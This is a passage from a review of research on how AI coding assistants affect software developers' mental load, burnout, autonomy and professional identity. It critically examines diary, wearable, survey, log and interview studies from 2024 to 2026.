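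The researchers let starting levels differ between people but assumed that AI shifted everyone's rating by the same amount. The one-point figure is therefore an average, and AI may have relieved some developers while burdening others.

Developers generally felt most productive in the tasks they found most demanding, so a higher demand rating is not necessarily bad for them. Working on an interesting bug, for example, may be both tiring and enjoyable. The diary had no questions about stress or enjoyment, so its ratings cannot be used to separate welcome effort from strain.

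### Whether the tool or the task was demanding

The developers chose when to use AI, so the extra point could come from the tasks they used it for and not from the tool. Two debugging jobs may each take 50 minutes, although one involves a misspelled variable and the other a fault that appears only under heavy traffic. If the developer asks AI for help with the second, the extra load will look like an effect of AI because the statistical model doesn't include task difficulty.

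The companion paper finds this explanation less likely, because participants said they used AI for monotonous, routine work. Its researchers suspect that the load came from switching between tools and from checking and adjusting the output. Their reasoning is plausible but relies on participants' general descriptions of their habits. Participants also named debugging among their three most frequent uses of AI, and debugging is often not routine.

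The gap was smaller when the companion paper compared only development tasks, which averaged 4.72 with AI and 4.14 without it, a difference of 0.58. That comparison used a larger set of diary entries and did not adjust for task length, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. Still, the one-point gap may come partly from the 20 or so AI-assisted tasks outside development, because people may use AI for a planning job or an email when it is unusually hard.

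The researchers also encouraged participants to use AI for at least one continuous hour a day, which could have biased the result in either direction. To fill the hour, developers may have used AI on tasks it didn't suit and found them more tiring than their usual AI work. Or they may have used it on easy tasks they would normally have done alone, which would shrink any difference caused by saving AI for hard problems. Some participants were also still learning, as 12 of the 22 said the study had affected how they viewed generative AI, and these 12 had started with less experience of it.

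The developers reported similar load whether or not the AI helped. They rated development tasks with AI 4.70 for load when it was helpful and 4.88 when it was not, a difference that could easily be chance. They felt more productive when it helped. The companion paper concludes that load comes from dealing with the assistant, while perceived productivity depends on the quality of its output. However, the developers found AI unhelpful in only about a dozen development tasks, too few to show that helpfulness has no effect on load.

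A stronger test would randomly decide which of a developer's tasks may involve AI, as METR did in its trials of open-source developers. The result would not depend on which tasks people choose to give to AI, but researchers would probably have trouble finding volunteers, as METR did.

### What the wristbands added

The wristband data could serve as a check on the diary, since a pulse does not depend on how someone reads a rating scale. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues used eleven body measurements: four from the heart, four from skin conductance and three from skin temperature. They tested whether each one helped explain the load ratings in a model that already included AI use, task category, task length and the person.

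Ten of the eleven measures added nothing detectable after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The exception was the variability of skin temperature during a task. A steadier temperature went with a higher load rating, but this explained only a further 1.4% of the variation in ratings. A combined model with heart, skin-conductance and temperature measurements explained a further 1.9%, which fell just short of statistical significance.

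The correction matters because anyone who tries many measurements will probably find a link by luck. With eleven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43

The temperature result was barely significant after the correction, and it was no longer significant when the researchers grouped the seven-point ratings into low, medium and high. An earlier field study by the same group had linked load to average skin temperature, but this study did not find that link. The temperature result may not reflect mental effort, since people who are concentrating tend to stay in the same chair in the same room.

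These results give little support for using wristbands to measure stress. The developers rated their mental load but not their stress, so the study could not rule out that the heart and skin readings responded to stress. Even if they did, heat and movement would also have affected them. The study could have detected a moderate link between the signals and mental load but might have missed a weak one, though a weak link would be of little use to a manager who wanted to know how a particular developer was doing.

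Brandebusemeyer and colleagues recommend using wearables alongside developers' own ratings to compare tools and ways of working across groups, but advise against using them to assess individuals or automate decisions at work. In separate work on the group's earlier data, models fitted to each person predicted load best, which suggests the same wearable reading can mean different things for different people.

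### Two questionnaires, six months apart

Three days is too short to show whether the extra load fades with practice or wears people down. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) asked professional software engineers the same questions in October 2024 and April 2025. All used AI coding assistants, most often GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. The first questionnaire had 158 eligible respondents and the second had 101, with 95 people answering both.

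The engineers rated how AI had changed their productivity and the three parts of the DevEx framework: feedback loops, cognitive load and flow. On each scale, 1 meant "much worse", 3 "about the same" and 5 "much better". A high score for cognitive load therefore means AI improved it.

Productivity ratings hardly changed between the two rounds. In each, 84% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, and 77% of those who answered both times gave the same rating. Ratings of experience changed slightly more.

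| AI's effect on | October 2024 | April 2025 | Could the change be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | 3.73 | 3.95 | Unlikely (p = 0.038) |
| Cognitive load | 3.74 | 3.60 | Yes (p = 0.195) |
| Flow | 3.54 | 3.36 | Yes (p = 0.195) |

Vella and Blincoe call their overall result a productivity-experience paradox, in which engineers keep reporting productivity gains while their experience of the work erodes. The averages only weakly support the claim of erosion, because neither the fall in cognitive load ratings nor the fall in flow ratings was statistically significant. Vella and Blincoe point out that, with 94 people in the comparison, a small real decline could have gone undetected.

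Another limitation is that engineers were asked how AI affected their flow, not how much flow they had. All three averages were still above 3 in April 2025, so the typical engineer still thought AI improved flow and cognitive load, though the improvement they reported was slightly smaller than six months earlier. Their working days could have become better or worse over the same period for reasons that the answers would not reflect.

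The better evidence for the paradox is the rise in the number of engineers with a bad experience. Vella and Blincoe placed engineers in a negative group if they rated AI's effect on any of the three dimensions as 1 or 2. Among those who answered twice, this group grew from 13 people (14%) to 25 (27%). Vella and Blincoe do not report a significance test for this rise, but on a standard test for paired counts, it would be significant unless ten or more of the original 13 had left the group by April.

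The label "negative" is broad, however, and would cover an engineer who gave AI top marks for feedback loops and cognitive load but a 2 for flow. Flow was the most common complaint, shared by 19 of the 25 in April. One respondent reported less time "in the zone" because "I now find myself switching context more often".

The averages changed little because some engineers' ratings rose while others' fell. Over the six months, 35% lowered their rating for flow and 27% raised it, and the ratings became more spread out. AI disrupting the concentration of a growing minority would explain this pattern better than a general decline in flow. An evaluator who looked only at the average would miss that minority.

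Vella and Blincoe also suggest that AI may weaken the link between developer experience and productivity that DevEx assumes. The correlation between engineers' self-reported flow and productivity fell from 0.49 in October to 0.20 in April. Changes in an engineer's experience ratings were not associated with changes in their productivity rating, but this is weak evidence because about three-quarters of the engineers gave the same productivity rating both times, leaving little change to compare.

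Two in five of the original respondents did not return, and if people fed up with AI were less likely to answer a second questionnaire about it, the figures understate the growth of the negative group. Only current users could take part. Of those who answered twice, 82% had changed their combination of assistants, and the average number per person had risen from 1.9 to 2.9. Some of the lost flow could therefore come from juggling three tools, and none of it can be attributed to a single assistant.

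### Supervisory engineering work

Vella and Blincoe also asked whether engineers spent more or less time on six activities when they used AI: designing, writing, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), reviewing, testing and debugging. By April, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only activity with an average rating above "about the same", and it was only slightly above. The balance of the ratings shifted significantly from creating code towards checking it, although neither the ratings for creating nor those for checking changed significantly by themselves.

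In both rounds, 69% reported spending less time on the six activities overall. Vella and Blincoe propose that some of the missing time goes to work that the list does not cover, which they call supervisory engineering work. It has three parts:

- directing the AI, by stating what is wanted, supplying context and trying again when the result misses the mark
- evaluating its output, by reading it and deciding what to accept, change or reject
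- correcting it, by fixing errors and fitting the code into the existing system.

This involves more than code review, in which a reviewer normally receives a finished change from a colleague. An engineer working with an assistant directs the tool before there is any code to judge, and judges code while still writing it. One respondent described the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way".

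Vella and Blincoe compare this with older research on people who supervise automated systems. They cite an experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which operators were slower to take over when an automated decision aid failed. The automation also did not reduce the workload the operators reported. Supervising a coding assistant is more active than watching a control panel, since the engineer decides prompt by prompt what to hand over. It may therefore be less boring, though probably no less tiring.

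The evidence for this idea is written comments and a gap between ratings, and the study did not time any supervision. Some of the missing time may be time saved, as most of the engineers believed. Some engineers may also have checked AI output without thinking of it as "reviewing" or "testing". The category is still useful for questionnaires, because a survey that lists only traditional activities gives developers nowhere to report an hour spent rewording a request.

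The data also predate the spread of agents, which leave developers with less code to write and more work to supervise. In the 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues, agent users most often rated three things as highly mentally demanding: understanding code they had not written (59%), keeping up with changes across several files, sessions or agents (58%), and not knowing whether the output was right or finished (57%). All three involve evaluating work done by someone or something else.

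### Two years of editor logs

Logs can record changes in people's work that they don't notice and so wouldn't report in a questionnaire. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, used logs to follow 800 developers from October 2022 to October 2024. Half used the assistant built into JetBrains' code editors every month from April 2024, and half never used it. The researchers counted five kinds of action, almost 152 million events in all, and fitted a straight-line trend to each group's monthly totals. They also surveyed 62 professional developers who used AI.

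| Action in the logs | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users | What the 62 surveyed AI users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% more productive; 57% spent less time coding |
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | 44% edited their code more; 50% saw no change |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 | 48% thought code quality had improved |
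| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37% used more outside code; 19% used less |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% switched context more; 21% less; 53% saw no change |

The logs and the developers' accounts differ most on editing and switching. Deletions rose steeply among AI users, while half of the people surveyed reported no change in how often they edited. AI users also returned to the editor from other windows increasingly often, while non-users did so less often. In the survey, nearly as many people thought they switched less as thought they switched more.

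Slow change is hard to notice, which may explain some of this. If the monthly number of returns rises by 6.4 each month, that adds about one return every three working days, too few to notice from one month to the next. After two years, the increase is roughly seven a day. A developer asked to compare work today with work before AI has to remember how it felt a long time ago.

JetBrains' *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026) presents the logs and the survey as agreeing on productivity, since AI users typed more and respondents felt more productive. But more than half of the respondents also said they spent less time coding, which fits poorly with a steep rise in typing. Typing is also a questionable sign of productivity when the tool is meant to write code for people.

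The contrast between the logs and the survey is weaker evidence of misperception than it looks. The survey respondents came from a separate JetBrains research panel, so the study cannot show that any particular developer misjudged their own habits. The two sources also measured different things. The logs recorded returns to the editor, which might follow a search, a glance at a chat window or a two-hour meeting, whereas the survey defined context switching as moving between tasks or thought processes. A developer who looks up an error message and comes straight back has changed windows but may not have switched tasks or thought processes.

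The way the researchers chose the two groups may also have exaggerated the difference between them. Devices in the AI group had to show use of the assistant in each of the last seven months, so their owners were working in the editor in every one of those months. Devices in the other group only had to show some activity in October 2022 and in October 2024, so their owners could have been away for months, which the researchers recorded as zeros. This could make the trends diverge even if AI had no effect. Sergeyuk and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that keen adopters may differ from other developers in motivation, experience or type of work. Developers in the comparison group may also have used ChatGPT or other assistants that the logs did not record.

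Some of the extra deletions probably come from extra typing. For every additional 100 characters typed a month, AI users made about 17 more deletions and non-users about ten more. The remaining difference fits the researchers' view that AI users produce more code and discard more of it, but the logs do not record whether people found that tedious.

The logs also don't record how much developers worry about their code. The number of debugging sessions among AI users stayed level, but one developer in the follow-up interviews said of AI-written code, "I triple-check it, and even then, I still feel a bit uneasy."

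JetBrains has since collected logs on agents, which are now far more widely used. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 of the company's engineers for five weeks in the summer of 2026. They compared each engineer's commits (saved changes to the code) with the number of tokens, or units of text, that the engineer's agents had processed. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy weeks used at least 39 times as many tokens as light ones. The records did not show what the extra tokens were for. Engineers could have used them for research, planning or repeated attempts at the same fix, which would feel very different to the engineer. The company also ran a survey in the same period, but it was anonymous, so the researchers could not match engineers' answers to their logs.

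### Why AI can save effort and still go with harder tasks

Before the diary days, the SAP developers mildly agreed that AI reduced their mental effort at work, with an average rating of 3.59 out of 5. Vella and Blincoe's engineers also thought that AI improved their cognitive load. But the SAP developers later rated their AI-assisted tasks as more demanding than their other tasks. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues argue that both kinds of rating can be right.

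Memory may explain why ratings of single tasks can differ from summaries of months of work. When people look back over a long period, they give more weight to recent or striking events, such as an AI assistant writing 40 tests in a minute. A rating given for a single task also captures the dull 15 minutes spent finding out why three of those tests were wrong.

The two questions also lead to different comparisons. Asked about AI in general, a developer compares a job done with AI to the same job without it, whereas the diary data compare jobs done with AI to different jobs done without it. Suppose a developer would rate the load of a hard task 6 without AI and 5 with it, would rate an easy task 3 either way, and uses AI only for the hard one. In the diary, AI tasks average 5 and the others 3, so AI appears to add two points of load although it reduced the load of the hard task by one.

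Adjusting for task length is sensible, but it can also make AI-assisted work look more demanding. If AI cuts a two-hour job to one hour, the statistical model compares it with other one-hour jobs, which were smaller to begin with. The AI-assisted hour may well be more intense because it involves more decisions. But the developer has worked one demanding hour instead of two hours, and might reasonably say that AI saved effort.

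Developers may also mean different things by effort. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 72% agreed that agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required, although most respondents also found much of the supervision very demanding. Someone who thinks of effort as working out the code line by line will notice that much of it has gone, while a rating made just after checking an agent's changes is more likely to reflect the checking. Either kind of rating may miss some of the effort. White and colleagues found that students' reactions slowed with AI, but their workload ratings did not clearly change.

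Both of the developers' answers could therefore be right despite the mismatch. A diary could narrow the gap by asking, for each AI-assisted task, how demanding it would have been without AI. Developers would be guessing, and they have guessed badly about time. But they would be comparing the same task with and without AI, as they do when answering the general question, while the work was still fresh in their minds.

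## Surveys on burnout, pressure and autonomy

Surveys provide most of the evidence on burnout, pressure from managers and plans to leave a job because they can reach thousands of people, while studies using diaries and wristbands follow a few dozen closely. However, most researchers survey each person only once, so they can count the people who are burned out but can't easily tell why.

### A model of burnout in 442 developers

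Feng and colleagues ran the most detailed survey of AI and burnout among developers. They emailed members of 56 open-source communities, along with data science and professional groups, and kept the survey open for two weeks. Of 688 responses, 442 were valid. Nine in ten of these respondents were men, and 81% had at least six years of experience.

| What the items measured | Number of items | Example |
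|---|---|---|
| Organisational pressure | 4 | "My performance evaluations depend on how effectively I use AI tools" |
| Workload | 4 | "I often have to do more work than I can do well" |
| Autonomy | 3 | Whether they have enough authority to meet their responsibilities |
| Learning resources | 1 | Whether the employer provides time, training and resources to master AI |
| View of AI | 1 | "I feel positive about AI usage" |
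| Burnout | 4 | Manageable workload, exhaustion, loss of interest, job security |

Respondents answered every item on a five-point scale. Feng and colleagues then linked the answers with a structural equation model, a set of connected regressions in which each concept is a score built from several items. Following the job demands-resources model, they combined workload and organisational pressure into one score for demands, and autonomy and learning resources into one for resources. The software weighted the two parts of each score by how much they helped to explain burnout. It then estimated burnout from demands, resources and the respondent's view of AI:

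burnout = 0.40 × demands − 0.36 × resources − 0.25 × favourable view of AI

All scores are measured in standard deviations from the average. Someone one standard deviation above average on demands, and average on the rest, is predicted to be 0.40 standard deviations above average on burnout. If their resources were also one standard deviation above average, the prediction would drop to 0.04. The 95% confidence interval for demands runs from 0.31 to 0.48, and the intervals for the other two scores are also far from zero. Together, the three scores explain 40% of the variation in burnout.

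Workload contributed more than organisational pressure to the link between demands and burnout, and the weight for pressure was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). Autonomy contributed more than learning resources, though both were significant.

A second analysis compared companies of four sizes, from fewer than 50 employees to 5,000 or more. With each step up in size, organisational pressure rose by 0.41 points, autonomy fell by 0.13 and learning resources rose by 0.28. Developers in the largest companies reported about 1.2 points more pressure and 0.4 points less autonomy than those in the smallest. People in coding jobs felt more pressure than others, and people with longer careers had more autonomy.

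### Did AI cause the burnout?

Feng and colleagues conclude that adopting generative AI "heightens burnout by increasing job demands". Their data support a narrower claim, that developers with heavy workloads and little autonomy are more burned out. They asked respondents how often they used AI but left the answers out of both the structural model and the company comparison, so neither analysis shows whether heavy users are more burned out than light users. The study also had no comparison group without AI.

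The workload items that account for most of the link to burnout do not mention AI. A developer might agree with "My job requires me to work harder" because of an AI agent or because their team has lost two people. These questions appeared in a section about the demands of adopting AI, so some respondents may have answered with AI in mind. But long before coding assistants existed, psychologists had found that heavy demands predict burnout, and a similar survey from 2015 would probably have shown much the same link.

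The workload and burnout scores also overlap, because one of the four burnout items asks whether the workload is manageable. An overworked developer therefore scores high on both almost by definition. The two scores passed the usual statistical tests for being distinct, but the overlap probably makes the coefficient for demands somewhat too large. Re-estimating the model without that item would show by how much. Another burnout item asks about job security, so a developer who expects layoffs scores higher even if they are not tired.

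The comparison by company size also fits poorly with the conclusion. If pressure to adopt AI caused much burnout, burnout should be more common in large companies, where pressure was over a point higher and autonomy was lower. But neither burnout nor workload differed clearly by company size. Better training in large companies might have offset the pressure, or the pressure might be irritating without being exhausting.

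Feng and colleagues also describe autonomy as a buffer against burnout, meaning that it weakens the effect of heavy demands. Their equation has no term for this, so it predicts the same 0.36 benefit from extra resources whether a developer's workload is light or heavy. Testing for a buffer would require adding a term that multiplies demands by resources.

The coefficient for people's view of AI could reflect an effect in either direction. Enthusiasm may protect developers from burnout, or exhaustion may make them view AI more negatively, along with everything else at work. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey shows only associations, and that people already burned out may have adopted AI differently.

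The best evidence that AI itself added strain comes from the 221 respondents who wrote comments. One was "expected to do more now" and was working more than before because AI helped less than managers assumed. Another blamed managers: "the tools are fine, what they've done to leadership expectations is absolutely awful". Others complained of reviewing long, careless AI-generated changes from colleagues. These comments describe plausible ways AI could lead to overwork, but people with a grievance are more likely to leave an optional comment.

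### Large surveys of 2025 and 2026

Google's 2025 DORA survey compared people by how much they used AI. It reached about 5,000 technology professionals, 90% of whom used AI, for a median of two hours a day (*Knowledge Activation*, 2026). DORA's researchers found no clear link between AI adoption and burnout. Sev (2026), in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, a newsletter summary of the report, adds that over 80% felt more productive.

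This is better evidence on AI than the burnout model, because the researchers measured AI use. But it comes from a single questionnaire, and developers whom AI exhausts may use it less, which would make heavy users look healthier. An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects on different developers. Harvey (2026), in *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk on the DORA findings, argues that AI strengthens whatever an organisation already does well or badly. If so, it might relieve people in well-run teams and wear out people in chaotic ones.

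Houck and colleagues at Microsoft, in *The SPACE of AI* (2025), combined interviews and observation with a survey of more than 500 developers. Developers reported greater efficiency and satisfaction with AI, especially on routine work, but less effect on collaboration. For a newer survey, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), Microsoft invited 4,000 of its developers in August 2026 and received 331 answers, a response rate of about 8%. Of those who answered, 89.1% said AI helped them quite a bit or a lot. The low response rate and the focus on what AI had made possible make the survey poor evidence on strain. Microsoft also owns GitHub, which sells Copilot.

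Independent results show smaller gains in satisfaction. Developers surveyed for *The Fast and Spurious* reported only modest gains, with little change in most SPACE dimensions. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), 28% of developers reported noticeably less friction than before AI. The share who saved ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year.

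TechEquity, a nonprofit that campaigns on the tech industry's economic effects, reported far more strain, with nearly eight in ten tech workers in its survey saying AI had raised their stress. The figure covers tech workers in general, and a campaigning group may attract respondents who have complaints. HackerRank, which sells coding tests to recruiters, ran a much larger survey. Its 13,000 respondents were under increasing pressure to deliver faster because of AI tools, according to *Developers feel weight of AI demands* (Wright, 2025).

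In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, a third of respondents were unhappy at work, but 62% viewed AI tools favourably and 22% unfavourably. Among daily users, 71% were positive. The share who were happy at work rose from about 20% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, then fell to 22% in 2026. Use of AI tools also rose between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, from 62% to 79%, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

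*How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026), a report in a newsletter for people who build tech products, is based on a survey of 5,332 working tech professionals, including designers, researchers and founders as well as engineers. The share with significant burnout was 55.7%, up from 44.7% a year earlier. In surveys of this size, an 11-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but it might reflect a change in who answered.

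Segal and Rachitsky also asked how AI had changed the way people saw themselves professionally. About half felt "amplified", 14% felt destabilised and 5% felt diminished. Burnout was higher in the last two groups. People's answers also predicted their career optimism better than role, seniority and company size combined. Manager quality was the strongest predictor of burnout, so an evaluator measuring a tool's effect on burnout would have to account for differences between managers, which could easily be larger than differences between tools.

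Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,463 people between July and September. Of these, 62% had experienced burnout at some point in their careers, the same share as the year before. This figure is a poor measure of burnout in the past year, because a developer who burned out in 2015 would still be counted in every later survey.

Devographics also asked about recent mental states for the first time, and 66% of those who answered reported reduced motivation. But the list contained only problems, with no "none" option, and 18% of respondents skipped the question. Only 2% skipped a question about workplace issues that did have a "none" option. If the people who skipped the mental-state question had none of the listed problems, the share with reduced motivation falls to 54%.

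### The headlines of October and November 2026

Several news stories in these two months reported that AI was frightening or wearing out developers. At least two, and probably four, drew on one survey, in which the technology consultancy Adaptavist questioned 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands (Woollacott, 2026, *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology*). *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) gives the most complete figures.

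Some coverage went further than the survey's figures. In the headline of *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss*, which appears to draw on this survey, Cawley (2026) wrote that "most fear they'll lose their job if they don't use it", but Adaptavist's figure was 37%. Sugue's opening line was that half of developers use AI mainly to show managers they are adopting it. The survey found that 52% use it more often than they need to in order to meet their employer's expectations. A developer who would use an agent nine times a day anyway, and adds a tenth use to satisfy a manager, belongs in that 52% but does not use AI mainly for show.

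*AI is changing what it means to be a software developer* (Hale, 2026), which also seems to be based on the Adaptavist survey, has a headline about junior developers' career fears, but the survey does not show that these fears depend on experience. It found that 52% of early-career developers said expectations around AI had made them more anxious about their long-term prospects, compared with 54% of mid-career and 57% of experienced developers. If the three groups were about the same size, a gap of less than about eight points could be due to chance.

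Juniors may have different reasons for it. Three in ten of all respondents said AI was already harming their career progression, and respondents mentioned fewer chances to learn by doing. Feng and colleagues found that developers with shorter careers had less autonomy and poorer access to training, though not clearly more burnout.

Survey answers about job loss depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Segal and Rachitsky found that four in ten respondents worried about losing their jobs, but only 22% chose "losing my job to AI" as a worry. More chose having to do more work for the same pay (51%) or an unsustainable pace (46%). In *Concerns beyond the accuracy of AI output*, Storer (2025) interviewed eight development professionals for DORA. Four thought AI might displace development jobs, but none of those four feared for their own.

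*New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, 2026) appears to draw on the Stack Overflow survey published two days earlier. That survey's main result about work concerned unhappiness, which differs from burnout because a bored or underpaid developer can be unhappy but well rested.

### Compulsory and voluntary use

Among developers in Adaptavist's survey who said their employers were forcing them to use AI, 61% had become more anxious about their careers, compared with 54% of all respondents, and 36% said the anxiety was hurting their performance.

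The seven-point gap understates the difference between compulsory and voluntary use, because the 54% includes the people in the forced group. If *f* is the share of respondents whose employers force them to use AI, then

anxious share among everyone else = (54 − 61*f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

If half of the respondents were in the forced group, the figure for everyone else would be 47% and the true gap 14 points. If only a fifth were, the figure would be about 52% and the gap about nine points.

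Even a gap of 14 points would not show that requiring developers to use AI causes anxiety. Anxious developers may be quicker to describe a manager's encouragement as a requirement. Companies that require AI may also be more likely to be cutting staff, and 60% of all respondents said their employers expected them to do more with fewer resources because of AI. The figures also don't separate busy developers from those who think the rule is foolish, a comparison that would test the demands-resources model against self-determination theory.

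Comments from the burnout survey illustrate both compulsory and voluntary use of AI. One respondent's company was "forced to use AI, so a metric can be reported to the management", whether or not anybody needed it. Another was "free to continue my previous pre-AI behavior" and added AI where it seemed useful. In the statistical model, organisational pressure, the closest available measure of compulsion, did little to explain burnout once workload was accounted for. This score measures compulsion only roughly, because its items mix requirements from managers with dependence on colleagues who use AI. The autonomy score had a clearer link to burnout, but its items concern influence over work in general, not the choice of tool.

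Rules about AI need not reduce autonomy. According to Sev's summary of the DORA report, developers who knew which tools they could use and felt encouraged to experiment were more effective and met less friction. Developers can still choose whether to use AI when a rule only sets out what is allowed, but not when they have to meet a monthly usage target. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, developers ranked autonomy and trust to manage their own tasks first among their needs at work, ahead of pay.

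Usage targets also distort the data that companies use to judge their tools. In Adaptavist's survey, 58% of respondents said that AI use was becoming a formal performance measure, and 47% said that employers judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work. When people run extra prompts to meet a target, the rise in usage may be a sign of strain and is very little evidence that the tool helps.

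### Why some surveys find strain and others relief

The surveys asked different people different questions, and most of the disagreement comes from that.

| Survey | Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segal and Rachitsky | 5,332 tech professionals | Burnout at present | 55.7%, up 11 points in a year |
| Devographics | 5,463 developers | Burnout at any time in a career | 62%, no change |
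| DORA | About 5,000 technology professionals | Burnout, compared with AI adoption | No clear link |
| Feng and colleagues | 442 developers | Burnout, compared with workload and autonomy | Higher with more work and less autonomy |
| TechEquity | Tech workers | Whether AI raised their stress | Nearly 80% said it had |
| Adaptavist | 1,000 developers | Whether AI makes the job more stressful | 37% said it does |
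| Houck and colleagues | Over 500 developers | Effects of AI on work | More satisfaction and efficiency |
| Stack Overflow | 14,428 respondents | View of AI tools at work | 62% favourable |

Burnout could be high even if AI had no effect on it, because developers had many other reasons to burn out. Nearly one in ten Devographics respondents had been laid off in the previous nine months. The first two rows therefore describe how tech workers are doing and, on their own, provide almost no evidence about the effects of assistants.

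Asking people whether AI raised their stress requires them to imagine the same job without AI, which developers did poorly when METR asked them about speed. Answers to such questions also vary widely. Feng and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 77% of AI users said AI had increased their workload, whereas 83% of the agent users Wu and colleagues surveyed in 2026 said agents had reduced theirs. The two groups used different tools in different years, and the second group had chosen to use agents, or at least kept using them.

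TechEquity's figure is about twice Adaptavist's for what looks like the same question, most likely because the respondents and phrasing differed. Someone who reads about layoffs but finds the coding assistant pleasant may agree that "AI has raised my stress", whereas "AI makes my job more stressful" concerns the work. Adaptavist's 37% is also only the share who agreed, so the other 63% could include an unknown number of people whom AI has made calmer.

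The survey results fit the business interests of the organisations behind them. Google and Microsoft, whose researchers found either no added burnout or greater satisfaction, sell coding assistants. Adaptavist's spokesman used its findings to argue that employers should give developers more time, autonomy and support, which is the sort of change consultancies help with. These interests don't make the figures false, but sponsors choose the questions, and a survey about what AI lets people do will produce more positive answers than one about pressure from management.

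Some of the disagreement comes from individual people having mixed feelings. Segal and Rachitsky let respondents choose several emotions about AI, and 77% picked at least one positive and one negative. In the same survey, 82% said AI made them more productive, while 41% worried that the quality of their work was falling. A developer with mixed feelings would sincerely report satisfaction in one survey and strain in another.

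### Commitment and leaving

None of the published results from these surveys directly measures attachment to an employer. Plans to leave are the nearest substitute, but a developer may like the team and still look for another job because layoffs seem likely, while one who feels no attachment may stay because nobody else is hiring.

Dice, a careers site for tech workers, surveyed over 1,000 professionals in the United States for *The Defensive Job Market*, its report on sentiment in 2026. Of those surveyed, 74% planned to change employers, although they had little confidence in the job market. Dice attributes these plans to necessity rather than opportunity. In the same report, burnout rose by nearly 50% and AI use quadrupled, but the two increases may be unrelated. Dice earns money when people change jobs, and users of a careers site are more likely than other workers to be looking for a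 new one.

Other surveys cover leaving the profession. In Devographics' survey, 26% of the developers who answered the question thought they would likely have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. That measures fear of being pushed out, which can be strongest in people who want to stay. In Adaptavist's survey, 43% said software development was becoming a less attractive career. Segal and Rachitsky found that 53% would steer a newcomer away from their own role, though nearly half were optimistic about their own careers.

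Adaptavist's spokesman warned that usage targets were creating "fertile ground for an exodus, one KPI at a time". The survey gives some reason for concern, as 40% of all respondents and 52% of women said AI was making the work less enjoyable. But the reported figures cover anxiety and enjoyment, not how many developers intend to resign or whether that intention is more common among those with usage targets.

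Stack Overflow reports on its results page that the share of freelance or self-employed respondents rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year, and treats this as technologists finding freedom from unsatisfying jobs. But the 10.5% are respondents who chose "just me" when asked the size of their organisation. In its own blog post on the survey, Stack Overflow notes that the percentage of freelancers, contractors and self-employed people stayed about the same. Many of the new one-person organisations may therefore belong to people who were already working for themselves.

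## Interviews and case studies on identity, ownership and the pace of work

Interviews and long periods of observation can show how a coding assistant contributes to strain, which surveys rarely can. In an hour-long interview, a researcher can learn that an engineer is tired from reading every line of generated code, and reads it all because they are responsible for what it does. Such accounts show how strain may arise and what the change means to the person. They don't show how common the experience is, because a few dozen volunteers aren't a representative sample of the profession. They also can't prove that AI caused the strain, because there is no comparison group doing the same job without AI.

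### A Danish software company one year into AI

For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari interviewed 21 people at a Danish company with 1,200 employees, which they call SoftHouse. The company makes software for public health, taxation and government, where a failure can have safety or legal consequences. SoftHouse launched its AI programme in January 2025 with GitHub Copilot. It dropped Copilot after three months because engineers complained about the quality of the code, and replaced it with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and chat application, Claude Desktop.

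The company encouraged its staff to use AI but did not require it. It gave each project an "AI ambassador" and asked employees to rate their own use on a new five-level scale, from novice to running agents. Management hoped people would reach the upper levels. A year after the launch, the company had not met its goal of having half of its engineers adopt AI.

The researchers interviewed ten software engineers, three architects (who design the software's overall structure), three testers and five senior managers for about 50 minutes each. Nineteen of the 21 had worked in the industry for at least ten years. The researchers sorted the responses into five psychological costs, then asked 12 of the interviewees to read a 15-page report and point out anything wrong or missing. They found no reason in this feedback to change the categories.

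Accountability anxiety is the worry of having to answer for work that one can't fully vouch for. A senior engineer did not know how to make an app receive notifications on both Android and iOS. Knowing that Claude would analyse the problem and propose solutions took away his stress about starting, but then he wondered, "Can I stand behind it?" He said that AI "eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong". He could have truthfully answered either yes or no to a survey question about whether AI had reduced his stress.

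This anxiety increased mental workload. Another senior engineer read AI-written code line by line because he was accountable for it. He added that when AI lets you do more, "you feel like you need to do more". A colleague said that without responsibility for the code, the work "would be a lot faster". These comments help explain why the engineers can't skip what Vella and Blincoe call supervisory engineering work.

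Disrupted craft identity means that people no longer recognise themselves in their job. One lead engineer, who now prompts an AI and reads what it produces, said that "being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was".

Others described a loss of meaning and satisfaction. An engineer who had taken pride in using keyboard shortcuts well and navigating a codebase quickly said these skills were "not that important anymore". Another said the final product felt "like something I didn't make anymore".

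The fifth burden is uncertainty about which skills and habits will still be useful in a few months. The lead engineer worried about how to "establish a consistent workflow in this volatility". A test manager disliked having her AI use assessed, and because the news was full of layoffs, she thought people were "motivated to use AI by fear". Although the programme was voluntary, it could still feel compulsory because she thought people who used AI little might lose their jobs.

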